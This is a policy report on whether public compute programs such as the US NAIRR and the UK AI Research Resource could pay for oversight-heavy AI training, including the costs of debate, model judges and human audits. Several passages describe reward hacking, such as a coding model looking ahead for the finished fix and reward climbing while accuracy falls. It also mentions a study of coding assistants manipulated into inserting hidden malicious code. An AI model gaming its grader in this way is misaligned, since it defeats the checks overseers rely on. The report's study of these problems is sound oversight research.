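# Public compute programs as a way to pay for oversight-heavy AI training

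## What oversight-heavy training is and what it costs

Public compute is computing capacity that governments buy or subsidize for selected users, mostly university researchers and smaller firms. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, applies the term to any initiative that uses government funds to give particular groups access to computing resources, so it covers both state-owned supercomputers and vouchers for commercial cloud time. Governments have paid for supercomputers since the twentieth century, largely for weather forecasting, climate research and national security. Newer programs, including the US National AI Research Resource, the UK AI Research Resource and the EU's AI Factories, offer the kind of chips used to train AI models.

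Training a model also takes supervision, in which a person or a program checks what the model produces and feeds the verdict back into training. As models take on work that people cannot easily check, supervision gets more expensive, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to skimp on it. Public compute programs could help pay for it, since much of modern supervision consists of models checking other models. But these programs provide chip time, so they would not cover the part of the cost that goes to paying people.

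### Chips, hours and operations

The chip is usually a GPU (graphics processing unit), which engineers first designed to render images and which suits AI because it performs many calculations at once. Most public grants are given in GPU-hours, each the use of one chip for one hour. An hour on an old chip provides much less computing than an hour on a new one, so analysts convert mixed machines into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on specification sheets, and performance on real workloads can differ.

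Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total AI compute above 15 million H100-equivalents. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, calculated that the American pilot program came to roughly 5,000. That many H100s running nonstop for a year would provide about 44 million GPU-hours.

Training runs have a unit of their own, the FLOP, which is one floating-point operation: a single sum or product of two numbers. The total over a run measures how much computation went into the model. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and describes the speed of a machine.)

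Compute appeals to policymakers in large part because it comes in countable units, while hours of careful human checking are harder to count. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that officials can measure computing power, verify it and withhold it from a user much more easily than they can data or algorithms.

### Where supervision enters training

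In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Nobody grades the predictions, because the text already contains the right answers. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, often ones that people wrote or selected, so that it produces more like them. After that, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt is called an episode, or rollout. The grader may be a person, a program that runs a test on code, or another model that scores the attempt against a list of criteria.

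Supervision enters after pretraining, mostly during reinforcement learning. Weak supervision also does the most damage there, because training pushes the model toward whatever the grader wrongly rewards. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding model may pass a test by looking ahead in the project's history for the finished fix. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell training tasks, and the interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality.

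Research on scalable oversight addresses cases where ordinary grading fails because the grader cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues, who used it in 2016 to mean using limited human oversight effectively in training. Bowman and colleagues reframed it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. In practice the term covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided, usually by having other models help the human supervisor. Oversight-heavy training is training in which a large share of the cost goes to checking outputs or reasoning, whether people or models do the checking, though there is no agreed threshold for "large."

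*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also reports no documented case of a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, using scalable oversight protocols in production. Grading by a model judge is routine in the industry, but debate and related protocols are still at the research stage. The available cost figures therefore come from experiments, many of them run on a handful of GPUs.

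The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an otherwise equal unsafe one. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) dates the study of it to 2021, and most of the literature since then measures only the lost performance. *Safety Tax* (2025) looked at reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found that training for reasoning made the models less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored safety but weakened their reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this sacrifice inevitable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, counted as zero if the score doesn't drop, and offers a method meant to keep the tax at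 zero. A grant of GPU-hours can cover extra checking, but it can make up for a lower reasoning score only if somebody knows how to use additional compute to recover the lost skill.

### What each kind of supervision uses up

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second network (a reward model) to predict those ratings. The reward model then grades the many answers that no person reads. People do nearly all of their work before the training run. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write that human labels are expensive, that they are typically produced offline, which delays training, and that the model's answers may have changed in kind by the time the labels are used. The reward model adds little computing time. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*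 (2026), a training step on eight Nvidia A800 chips took 121.6 seconds with random scores instead of a grader and 131.6 seconds with a learned reward model, about 8 percent more.

Grading each step of a model's reasoning costs more than grading only the final answer. An outcome reward gives one point if the final answer is correct and nothing otherwise. A process reward scores each intermediate step and adds up the scores. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this shows where the reasoning went wrong as well as whether it did. In the landmark 2023 project *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people did all the checking, marking individual steps of solutions to math problems. The researchers released the labels as PRM800K and showed that supervising each step can improve mathematical reasoning.

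Later researchers mostly replaced the annotators with computation. In the Math-Shepherd method, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model takes the reasoning up to a given step and writes several continuations. The step's score is the fraction of them that reach the known answer. Suppose a solution has ten steps of equal length and the model writes eight continuations from each. It then writes 360 steps of new text to grade ten, which a person could grade in one careful reading. *Stop Summation* (2025) notes that generating these continuations takes a lot of compute, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports figures for a grader called HRM. Generating its step-level data took about 2,457 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and training the grader on that data took about 120.

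Work of that kind suits a GPU-hour grant almost perfectly, but the method requires a known correct answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) tries to remove that requirement by spending more compute on verification, and in its most elaborate format the grader writes a rationale before judging each step. Open-ended work by AI agents may have no right answer at any step, so *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank step-level grading against other methods for agents in production.

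Current practice relies mainly on model judges. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model scores each attempt in place of a human rater. The measured overhead varies too much for any single percentage to be representative. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training a search agent took 8.8 hours on four GPUs with the standard method and 11.7 hours on five GPUs with a judge, which ran on the fifth. The published increase of 33 percent measures elapsed time. In GPU-hours, the unit a public program would count, usage rose from 35.2 to 58.5, an increase of 66 percent.

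*JURY-RL* (2026) reports a baseline training step of about 100 seconds. A large judge model added about 80 seconds, even though it scored only one answer for each of the 128 questions in the step. Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs and so gives a guarantee no language model can, added about 200 seconds. Lean's share of the time falls later in the run, when the system has already verified more of the questions.

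The compute that oversight requires depends heavily on the size of the judge. *DecomposeRL* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight tiny judges that together are about a tenth of its size. The run with the big judge took 240 GPU-hours, half of them on the chip that hosted the judge. The run with the tiny judges took 48 GPU-hours, plus a one-time 24 to train them, and average accuracy fell from 86.3 to 85.8. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the more general claim that post-training tolerates a good deal of error in the grader. If that held everywhere, a public program would have little oversight compute to pay for. Compute for checking is also easily left out of reported totals. The same paper's total of about 11,300 H100 GPU-hours covers only the training of the models, while the judges ran separately, some of them through paid APIs.

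Debate remedies a weakness of judges that use little compute, but it takes more compute. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that models argue before a judge, in the hope that a flaw is easier to recognize once an opponent has pointed it out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most informative test so far, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it. In the debate version, the same model also acted as critic and wrote an attack on the solution, of at most 150 words, before the ruling. The judge voted eight times on each attempt. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the remainder.

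Kenton and colleagues kept the right answers out of the training reward in both the baseline and the debate version, using them only to measure results. In the baseline, the reward kept climbing while accuracy fell, a typical sign of reward hacking. Under debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent for the baseline, and 77.3 percent for a model trained directly on the known answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but it is more useful that accuracy under debate held up after its peak, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. With a still weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner, which counts somewhat against the claim that a cheap verifier is enough, although an extra round of rebuttal made up for it.

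Nobody labels episodes in this design, and nearly all the extra cost is compute. The model has to generate the critiques, the judge has to read longer inputs, and only about half of each batch trains the solver. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and the solver took longer to reach its peak. The extra compute is spent for safety, though it also brings a modest improvement in performance. Some human work remains that a labeling budget wouldn't include. Without word limits, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing more, and researchers needed care and repeated attempts to find a balance.

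Elasky and colleagues used debate to label answers to programming and logic problems, but did no training afterwards. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided. A full debate used about 60,300 tokens and cost $0.059 per task. With opening statements only, it used about 30,600 tokens and cost $0.021, and the judge labeled answers just as well. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on three of five pairings of models. It did not help on the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A funder could cheaply test whether the critic is better than the judge at this before committing a large sum.

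Some often-quoted token multiples for debate come from a different technique with the same name. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), several models discuss a problem without a judge, and their accuracy is equal to or worse than a control's. They use 2.3 to 4.1 times as many tokens as the control because each model re-reads a growing transcript in every round. Debate before a judge also involves some of this re-reading.

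Researchers have not settled whether debate can work without people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives evidence against relying on weak AI judges. The Google DeepMind judge did hold up, but in mathematics, where answers are plainly right or wrong. If debate on subjects with less clear answers needs human judges, much of its cost would move from chips to salaries.

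Weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the argument. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels, have it label further examples, and fine-tune a large model on those imperfect labels. To see how well this worked, they also train a copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The score is the performance gap recovered:

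(large model on weak labels − small model) ÷ (ceiling − small model)

If the small model gets 60 percent right, the ceiling is 80 and the large model reaches 75, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. Human effort goes only into the original correct labels, and labeling with a small model takes little compute. Chip time mounts up with the refinements. *Trust Functions* (2026) observes that many of them need several teachers, repeated querying or multi-step pipelines. Measuring the ceiling takes another training run of the large model, so an academic group studying the method needs about twice as much large-model training as a company that only uses it.

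### What people cost relative to chips

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the pretraining text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They kept the estimate low on purpose by assuming that people write 30 words a minute, with no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel costs $150. Even so, the text would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training run. The ratio is about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

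Kandpal and Raffel use "should" in their title because they are arguing about what developers owe authors, but developers get most of this text for free. Web text is also not supervision, so the ratios cannot be used to estimate the cost of checking.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up estimates of the 2024 revenue of the large data-labeling companies (Scale AI alone took in about $870 million) and compared the total with the reported compute cost of training that year's leading models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Labeling revenue was about 3.1 times the compute cost. This ratio is biased upward, because labeling revenue presumably includes work for other customers, while the compute figure leaves out experiments done before the final training runs. Zhu and Kang also estimate costs for two individual models. MiniMax-M1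 used about 140,000 training samples. Having people label them at an assumed $100 each would have cost $14 million, compared with $500,000 for compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, they estimate $60,000 for 600 annotations and $360 for compute. The $100 is a guess, but they point out that even if it were ten times too high, labeling would still cost more than compute in both cases.

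Barber and Denain reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their interviewees put the price of one reinforcement-learning task, meaning the instructions plus a grader, at $200 to $2,000. For compute, they cite about $2,400 per task, from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each cost $480, and using the task five times brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize has a commercial interest in labs spending more on tasks, so its estimate deserves some suspicion. The gap is wider at company level. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, while projections for OpenAI's research compute in 2026 were about $19 billion.

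The disagreement is mostly over what counts as compute. Human data looks expensive next to the final training run alone, but minor next to everything a lab spends on chips for research. Company finances support the second comparison for budgets as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from serving its models. According to its stock-market filing, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of that year. Compute spending has grown since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

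None of this shows how the supervision budget divides between compute and salaries, which is what matters for a public program. A lab can spend most of its money on chips while most of what it spends on careful checking goes to salaries.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical training run, a developer trains a model over ten million episodes. Judge and critic models use 60,000 extra tokens on each episode, about what Elasky and colleagues measured for a full debate. People then audit 1 percent of the episodes to check the model judges' accuracy, spending half an hour on each at $60 an hour.

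The models use 600 billion tokens, which cost $600,000 at $1 per million. That price is realistic for small and mid-sized models, since the debates of Elasky and colleagues cost about 98 cents per million tokens. Auditing 100,000 episodes takes 50,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 25 people, and costs $3 million. The human audit accounts for five sixths of the total cost.

However, token prices vary widely. The judge models in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) ranged in price from free to $30 per million input tokens.

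| Price per million tokens | Judge and critic tokens | Human audit | Compute share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.6 million | $3 million | 17% |
| $5 | $3 million | $3 million | 50% |
| $10 | $6 million | $3 million | 67% |
| $30 | $18 million | $3 million | 86% |

Compute and audit time make up the same shares of the bill however many episodes are run. At $1 per million tokens, the lowest price, each episode costs 6 cents in tokens and 30 cents in audit time. The two costs are equal at $5 per million, and above that compute costs more. Dropping the rebuttals halves the tokens, which raises the price at which the costs are equal to $10. Auditing less lowers that price, but the developer would have to audit only one episode in 500 to bring it down to $1. As tokens get cheaper, the share of the bill that a compute program could pay shrinks.

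The $60 an hour is as uncertain as the token price. Kandpal and Raffel cite public estimates of annotators' pay that range from about $1 to $50 an hour. At $15 an hour, the audit would cost $750,000, close to the token bill at the lowest token price. But cheap auditors are of little use for the tasks scalable oversight is meant for, which untrained people cannot judge. At $100 per item, which Zhu and Kang assume for expert labels, the same audit would cost $10 million.

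The amount of oversight needed also depends on episode length. For a mathematics answer of a few thousand tokens, 60,000 tokens of argument is a lot of oversight. Mechanize's assumed episodes run to 500,000 tokens, and a critic that had to read a whole one would use far more than 60,000. A human auditor would also need more than half an hour. Compute and human time both grow with length, and there is no good evidence yet on which grows faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

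A grant of GPU-hours covers only the token column. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent (another assumption), $600,000 buys 300,000 GPU-hours, or about 34 chips running for a year, which is a modest request by the standards of a national program. The recipient would have to run judges on the granted machines, which rules out models available only through a company's paid interface. This is not a severe restriction, since the search-agent experiment used gpt-oss-120B, an openly downloadable OpenAI model that fits on a single H100.

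A grant of computing time without money, as in the UK's program, can't pay auditors' wages. If a government paid for every GPU-hour of checking in this example, at $1 per million tokens, the developer would still have to pay $3 million of the $3.6 million total.

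## The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers time on AI computers, along with datasets, software and access to commercial models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, runs the program. Other agencies, university computing centers and companies offer the resources, researchers apply for them, and a committee matches requests to resources. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own and doesn't pay wages, so a recipient would have to pay human auditors with other funds.

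### From task force to pilot

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to form a task force. According to NSF, the task force of experts from government, universities and private organizations began work in June 2021, met eleven times, recommended building the resource in phases, and disbanded in April 2023. NSF opened a two-year pilot in January 2024.

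CDO Magazine (2024) traces the NAIRR pilot to President Biden's executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. NSF's first call for proposals gave priority to work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and secondary consideration to healthcare, the environment and education. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reports more than 150 requests. In May 2024, NSF and the Energy Department announced the first 35 projects, 27 on NSF-funded machines and eight on the Energy Department's.

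AI safety lost its first place in the next call, which is reproduced in University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). It shared one entry with reliability, security and privacy, in a list that also included cancer treatment, power grids and manufacturing. By January 2026, the research priorities that Maytal Dahan of the Texas Advanced Computing Center showed to prospective applicants no longer mentioned safety. Dahan's *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (2026) lists six focus areas, and the closest is AI methods that enable scientific discovery and "improve AI interpretability, security and trust." Research on oversight would fit in that area, but it would compete with all the other research there.

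### How much compute the program allocates

The best public estimate of the program's computing power comes from *The NAIRR Pilot*, by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. CSET added up the peak speeds of the six computing resources in the initial pilot and got 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about as much as 5,000 H100s. This matches the figure from Nagar and Eaves, but it overstates the program's size because 87.5 percent of the total came from Summit, a supercomputer that the Energy Department planned to retire in October 2024. Summit is missing from Dahan's list of machines.

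CSET also estimated how much compute researchers actually received. NAIRR projects had about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is one server, often with several GPUs). CSET multiplied the hours on each machine by its speed, leaving out 750,000 hours that NSF had not tied to a particular machine, and arrived at 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single project with all of this compute could have trained GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

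At the H100 speed that CSET's conversion implies, 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about 1.2 million H100-hours, or 135 chips running for a year. That is under 3 percent of what 5,000 H100s would provide in the same time. The 300,000 GPU-hours of judge and critic time in the hypothetical training run would have used about a quarter of what NAIRR had allocated to all its early projects.

The machines have improved since. Dahan lists about 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation at five university centers, most of them in the Vista system in Texas and DeltaAI in Illinois, plus about 900 older A100s. If NAIRR had all the newer chips around the clock, they would supply roughly 12 million GPU-hours a year. It gets only a share of that time, because the centers also serve scientists outside the program. In its announcements, NSF usually reports the number of projects (more than 800 by September 2026) and students,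 but it doesn't give a running total of GPU-hours.

The largest single allocation is also hard to identify. It probably went to one of the Energy Department's early projects, because a project on Summit in 2024 had to be able to use at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs, at once. NSF seldom gives the hours allocated to the projects it describes. One exception is in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, where NSF reports that David Baker, a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas. If those are GPU-hours, they would cover about twenty runs of the DecomposeRL experiment with its large judge, at 240 GPU-hours a run. That would be enough for a decent academic paper on oversight, but not for a company to supervise a commercial model.

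### Who may apply, and on what terms

Dahan describes the conditions for an allocation as of January 2026. The project must involve AI, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organization physically based in the United States. Universities and nonprofits of any size qualify. Companies "may be eligible," and NSF wants the next phase to give startups and small businesses more ways to gain access. Researchers do not need US citizenship to use most of the machines. Recipients have 12 months to use their allocation, up from six in the NAIRR Pilot's first call. They must report on progress and make their research products openly available. NSF publishes each lead researcher's name with details of the allocation.

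Open release is the NAIRR condition that matters most to a commercial developer. A company that wants to keep its model or grading data private has little use for NAIRR, however cheap the computing time is. A university group gives up nothing by accepting the condition, because it would publish anyway.

An application is at most three pages long, and at least two reviewers read it. They judge whether the project fits the focus areas, whether the team is ready and experienced, whether the method is feasible, whether the applicants need the resource, and whether they have justified the amount. The criteria do not cover how the applicants will supervise a model during training. A careful plan for checking outputs earns no credit in itself, and because checking raises the number of hours requested, reviewers could suggest cutting it. The matching committee may reduce a request on the reviewers'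 suggestion or because too few machines are available.

Some features of NAIRR suit oversight research. Applicants can request tokens, credits or dollars as well as GPU-hours, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the partners that supply model access. Researchers can therefore request a commercial model to use as the judge, within the limits the company sets, which they could not do with a grant of machine time alone.

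A start-up route also gives up to three months on a single resource, with a decision within two weeks. That is about right for first checking whether a critic model is good enough for debate to help. The ordinary route is slower, since a decision can take three months and access another one to three weeks. A doctoral student can plan around that delay, but a company in the middle of a training run can't.

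### Projects close to oversight

None of the projects NSF has highlighted trained a model under heavy supervision or studied scalable oversight, though several worked on related topics. The highlighted projects are only a handful of more than 800, so others may well have done either.

The project closest in spirit to oversight research is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, it will use NAIRR resources and the DeltaAI cluster to let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. That could eventually help overseers who can't judge an answer from the output alone. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate a coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output looked normal, and found that this was possible.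 The danger there comes from an attacker rather than a badly supervised training run, but a grader faces much the same difficulty in both cases. Doctoral students at the University of Utah used DeltaAI to measure how reliable and trustworthy compressed language models are.

Other recipients did train models, under ordinary supervision. The AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture trained a model on 134 million captioned images to identify pests. A Cornell group with a start-up allocation built KnotGym, a simulated environment in which models tie and untie ropes, and trained several kinds of AI system in it. A program can presumably check whether the knot is correct, so the training doesn't need an expensive judge.

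NSF does not report the computing hours for any of these projects. The list shows a preference for studying finished models and applying AI to science, both of which take less compute than training under supervision. NSF's biggest commitment to training language models is separate from NAIRR. NSF put $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, into a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science.

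### Whether it subsidizes frontier labs

NAIRR's partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train some of the most capable models, but the listed contributions suggest that companies are subsidizing the program rather than the reverse. The contributions on NSF's list that have a dollar value total about $57 million. Nvidia accounts for $30 million of this, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud service, and Microsoft for $20 million in cloud credits. These are in-kind gifts, presumably valued at the donors' own prices, so they probably cost the companies less than the stated amounts.

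The frontier labs gave much less. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to its Claude model. Meta offered to collaborate on research with its Llama models. OpenAI's $1 million is the contribution closest to oversight. It would pay for about 17 million debates at the 5.9 cents per debate that Elasky and colleagues spent. That is a generous budget for academic research but negligible for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on compute.

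The donors do get something back. Students and professors learn on their products. Representatives of every resource provider sit on the matching committee, so applicants who don't want the companies to see their applications have to ask for government machines only. Companies can also collaborate directly on research projects through a route called Deep Partnerships. Since recipients must publish, a lab can adopt any useful oversight method that a NAIRR project finds without having funded the research. This is the strongest case for calling NAIRR a subsidy to frontier labs, but the subsidy is small, and it would do the most good where a lab adopted a safety method it wouldn't have developed itself.

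Dependence on the donors is the more serious problem, because a multi-year training program can't rely on gifts that come and go. Dahan lists Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause" in January 2026. She gives no reason, and the companies may have used up what they pledged for a two-year pilot. But Nvidia's cloud computing alone accounted for about 40 percent of the gifts with a dollar value. Other donors have come in. NSF announced one million H100-hours from Voltage Park, a cloud company, which is nearly as much as NAIRR's whole allocation in mid-2024.

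### The Operations Center and the budget

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). On September 1, 2026, NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center to continue the program. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, under a five-year, $35 million award. The center will coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources, build a single national portal, train and support users, run a user forum and take over functions from the pilot (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

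The $35 million award doesn't pay for GPU time for research projects. Under the competition rules in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the center gets no money to do research, to buy or run the computers that researchers use, or to hold competitions for new resources. The award comes to $7 million a year, which at $2 an hour would rent 3.5 million H100-hours annually, nearly three times the estimated allocation of mid-2024. The money may still be well spent, since the resource needs people to run its portal and answer questions, but more compute for oversight would have to come from elsewhere. NSF will review the center after 24 months and may renew it for another five years if funds are available.

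New chips are more likely to come through the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million program that NSF announced in August 2026. These partnerships of state and local governments, universities, industry and philanthropy are supposed to widen access to compute and train technical staff. The Operations Center will coordinate with them. It is not yet clear how much of the $100 million will go to hardware.

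Congress has provided modest sums. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee set aside $30 million for the pilot in fiscal year 2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The House later passed an appropriations bill with the same amount, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, written for an advocacy group that had lobbied for the funding. If NSF spent all $30 million on rented H100s at $2 an hour, it would get 15 million GPU-hours, or about 1,700 chips for a year. The real figure would be far lower.

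NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655 million for AI across the agency, but that passage gives no separate figure for NAIRR. Trade reports have mentioned an extra $400 million for the program. NSF's announcement of the Operations Center doesn't include that sum, so the figure isn't reliable until NSF or Congress documents it.

NAIRR also lacks a law of its own. The CREATE AI Act would provide one, but earlier Congresses did not pass it. MeriTalk reported in September 2026 that a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced legislation earlier in the year to establish NAIRR, and that the program still had no permanent status. NSF's AI page, retitled *Super Intelligence* after an executive order of September 29, still lists the "National AI Research Resource Pilot." *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) describes the new center as still defining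 how a permanent resource will work. This is partly an opportunity for oversight, since the terms are not yet fixed. It also means that any promise of compute lasts only as long as the next appropriation.

Meanwhile, the administration's attention has moved to the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In March 2026 the department opened a $293 million call for proposals, nearly ten times NAIRR's $30 million, with a first deadline about six weeks later. NSF has a supporting role, and the Operations Center's deputy director says the center is aligned with the mission. Research that uses AI to find new materials or drugs clearly fits the mission. Research on supervising AI fits less clearly, though scientists who rely on AI results have good reason to want them checked.

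### Controlled access to models that others have trained

Ellen Zegura, then acting head of NSF's computing directorate, said in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* that there would be capabilities "at the very highest end that NSF will be priced out of." She said the agency aims one level down, where a wide range of researchers can work, but close enough that an idea tested there can move up: "you have to be in shooting distance." Staying close matters especially for oversight, because a method that works on a small open model may fail on a much stronger one.

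In 2022, before the pilot existed, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, proposed a way around the price. Their paper, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, argued that NAIRR should offer "structured access" to large existing models. Researchers would use a model through an interface that controls what they can do with it, while its host keeps the weights. NAIRR would build the interface, let researchers spend their compute budgets on models hosted there or elsewhere, and look for ways to persuade companies and agencies to make models available. Researchers would have to apply separately to use riskier models.

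Examining a model that somebody else has trained is far cheaper than training one. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of compute, probably nearer $24. They also estimated that the United States had about 19,000 doctoral students in AI. Giving each of them $500 of compute would cost about $9.5 million, roughly the cost of training Gopher, a large DeepMind model. Prices and models have changed a great deal since then, but the difference in cost is still large.

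Part of the proposal has been carried out. Researchers can now request tokens and credits through NAIRR, although these are separate donations from particular companies rather than a budget to spend on any model. The National Deep Inference Fabric offers some of the deeper access that the proposal asked for. Training under oversight, however, requires more than an ordinary interface. A researcher can use one to test whether a judge catches a strong model's mistakes, but has to change the model to learn what happens when the judge's verdicts are used in training. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the interface to allow fine-tuning. Full reinforcement learning with an outside grader would require more from a company, because it would have to let outsiders alter its model thousands of times and keep its chips running throughout.

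In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, submitted to the task force, Heim and Anderljung (2022) added that NAIRR should demand more care from projects that get more compute. Small projects would describe their plans, sign a code of conduct and face spot checks. Large ones would follow the federal risk-management framework for AI and could face outside audits or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They chose compute as the measure because it is easy to quantify and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and so more consequential.

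They suggested setting the thresholds at a fraction of the compute in the final training run of a leading model. By CSET's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so to reach even a tenth of that, a project would have needed nearly two thirds of all the compute that NAIRR had allocated by mid-2024. A workable threshold would have to be much lower, and it would still miss groups that fine-tune a powerful open model with a modest grant, which is how most academic work on oversight is done. Audits also need staff, and FedScoop reports that NSF lost more than 500 workers in 2025.

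## The UK AI Research Resource

The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives British researchers and companies free time on AI supercomputers. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, runs it with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which inherited the program in 2026 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The British government paid for dedicated machines and decides who uses them, whereas NAIRR relies on machines and services that its partners contribute. AIRR's offer is narrower, though, because successful applicants receive only computing time on nearly every route.

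### The machines and the twentyfold pledge

The larger machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each chip combines an H100-generation GPU with an ordinary processor. Running nonstop for a year, the chips would supply about 48 million GPU-hours, four times as many as the newer chips on NAIRR's list. The machine cost £225 million, according to Olson (2026) in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that it ranked eleventh in the world in November 2025 and fifteenth a year later.

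Government websites still differ on the resource's second machine because Cambridge changed it during 2026. The original was Dawn, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. Its successor, Zenith, entered early-access service in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. UKRI's guidance for applicants, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, has listed Zenith in place of Dawn since October 15, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* now names only Isambard-AI and Zenith. New applicants therefore choose between those two.

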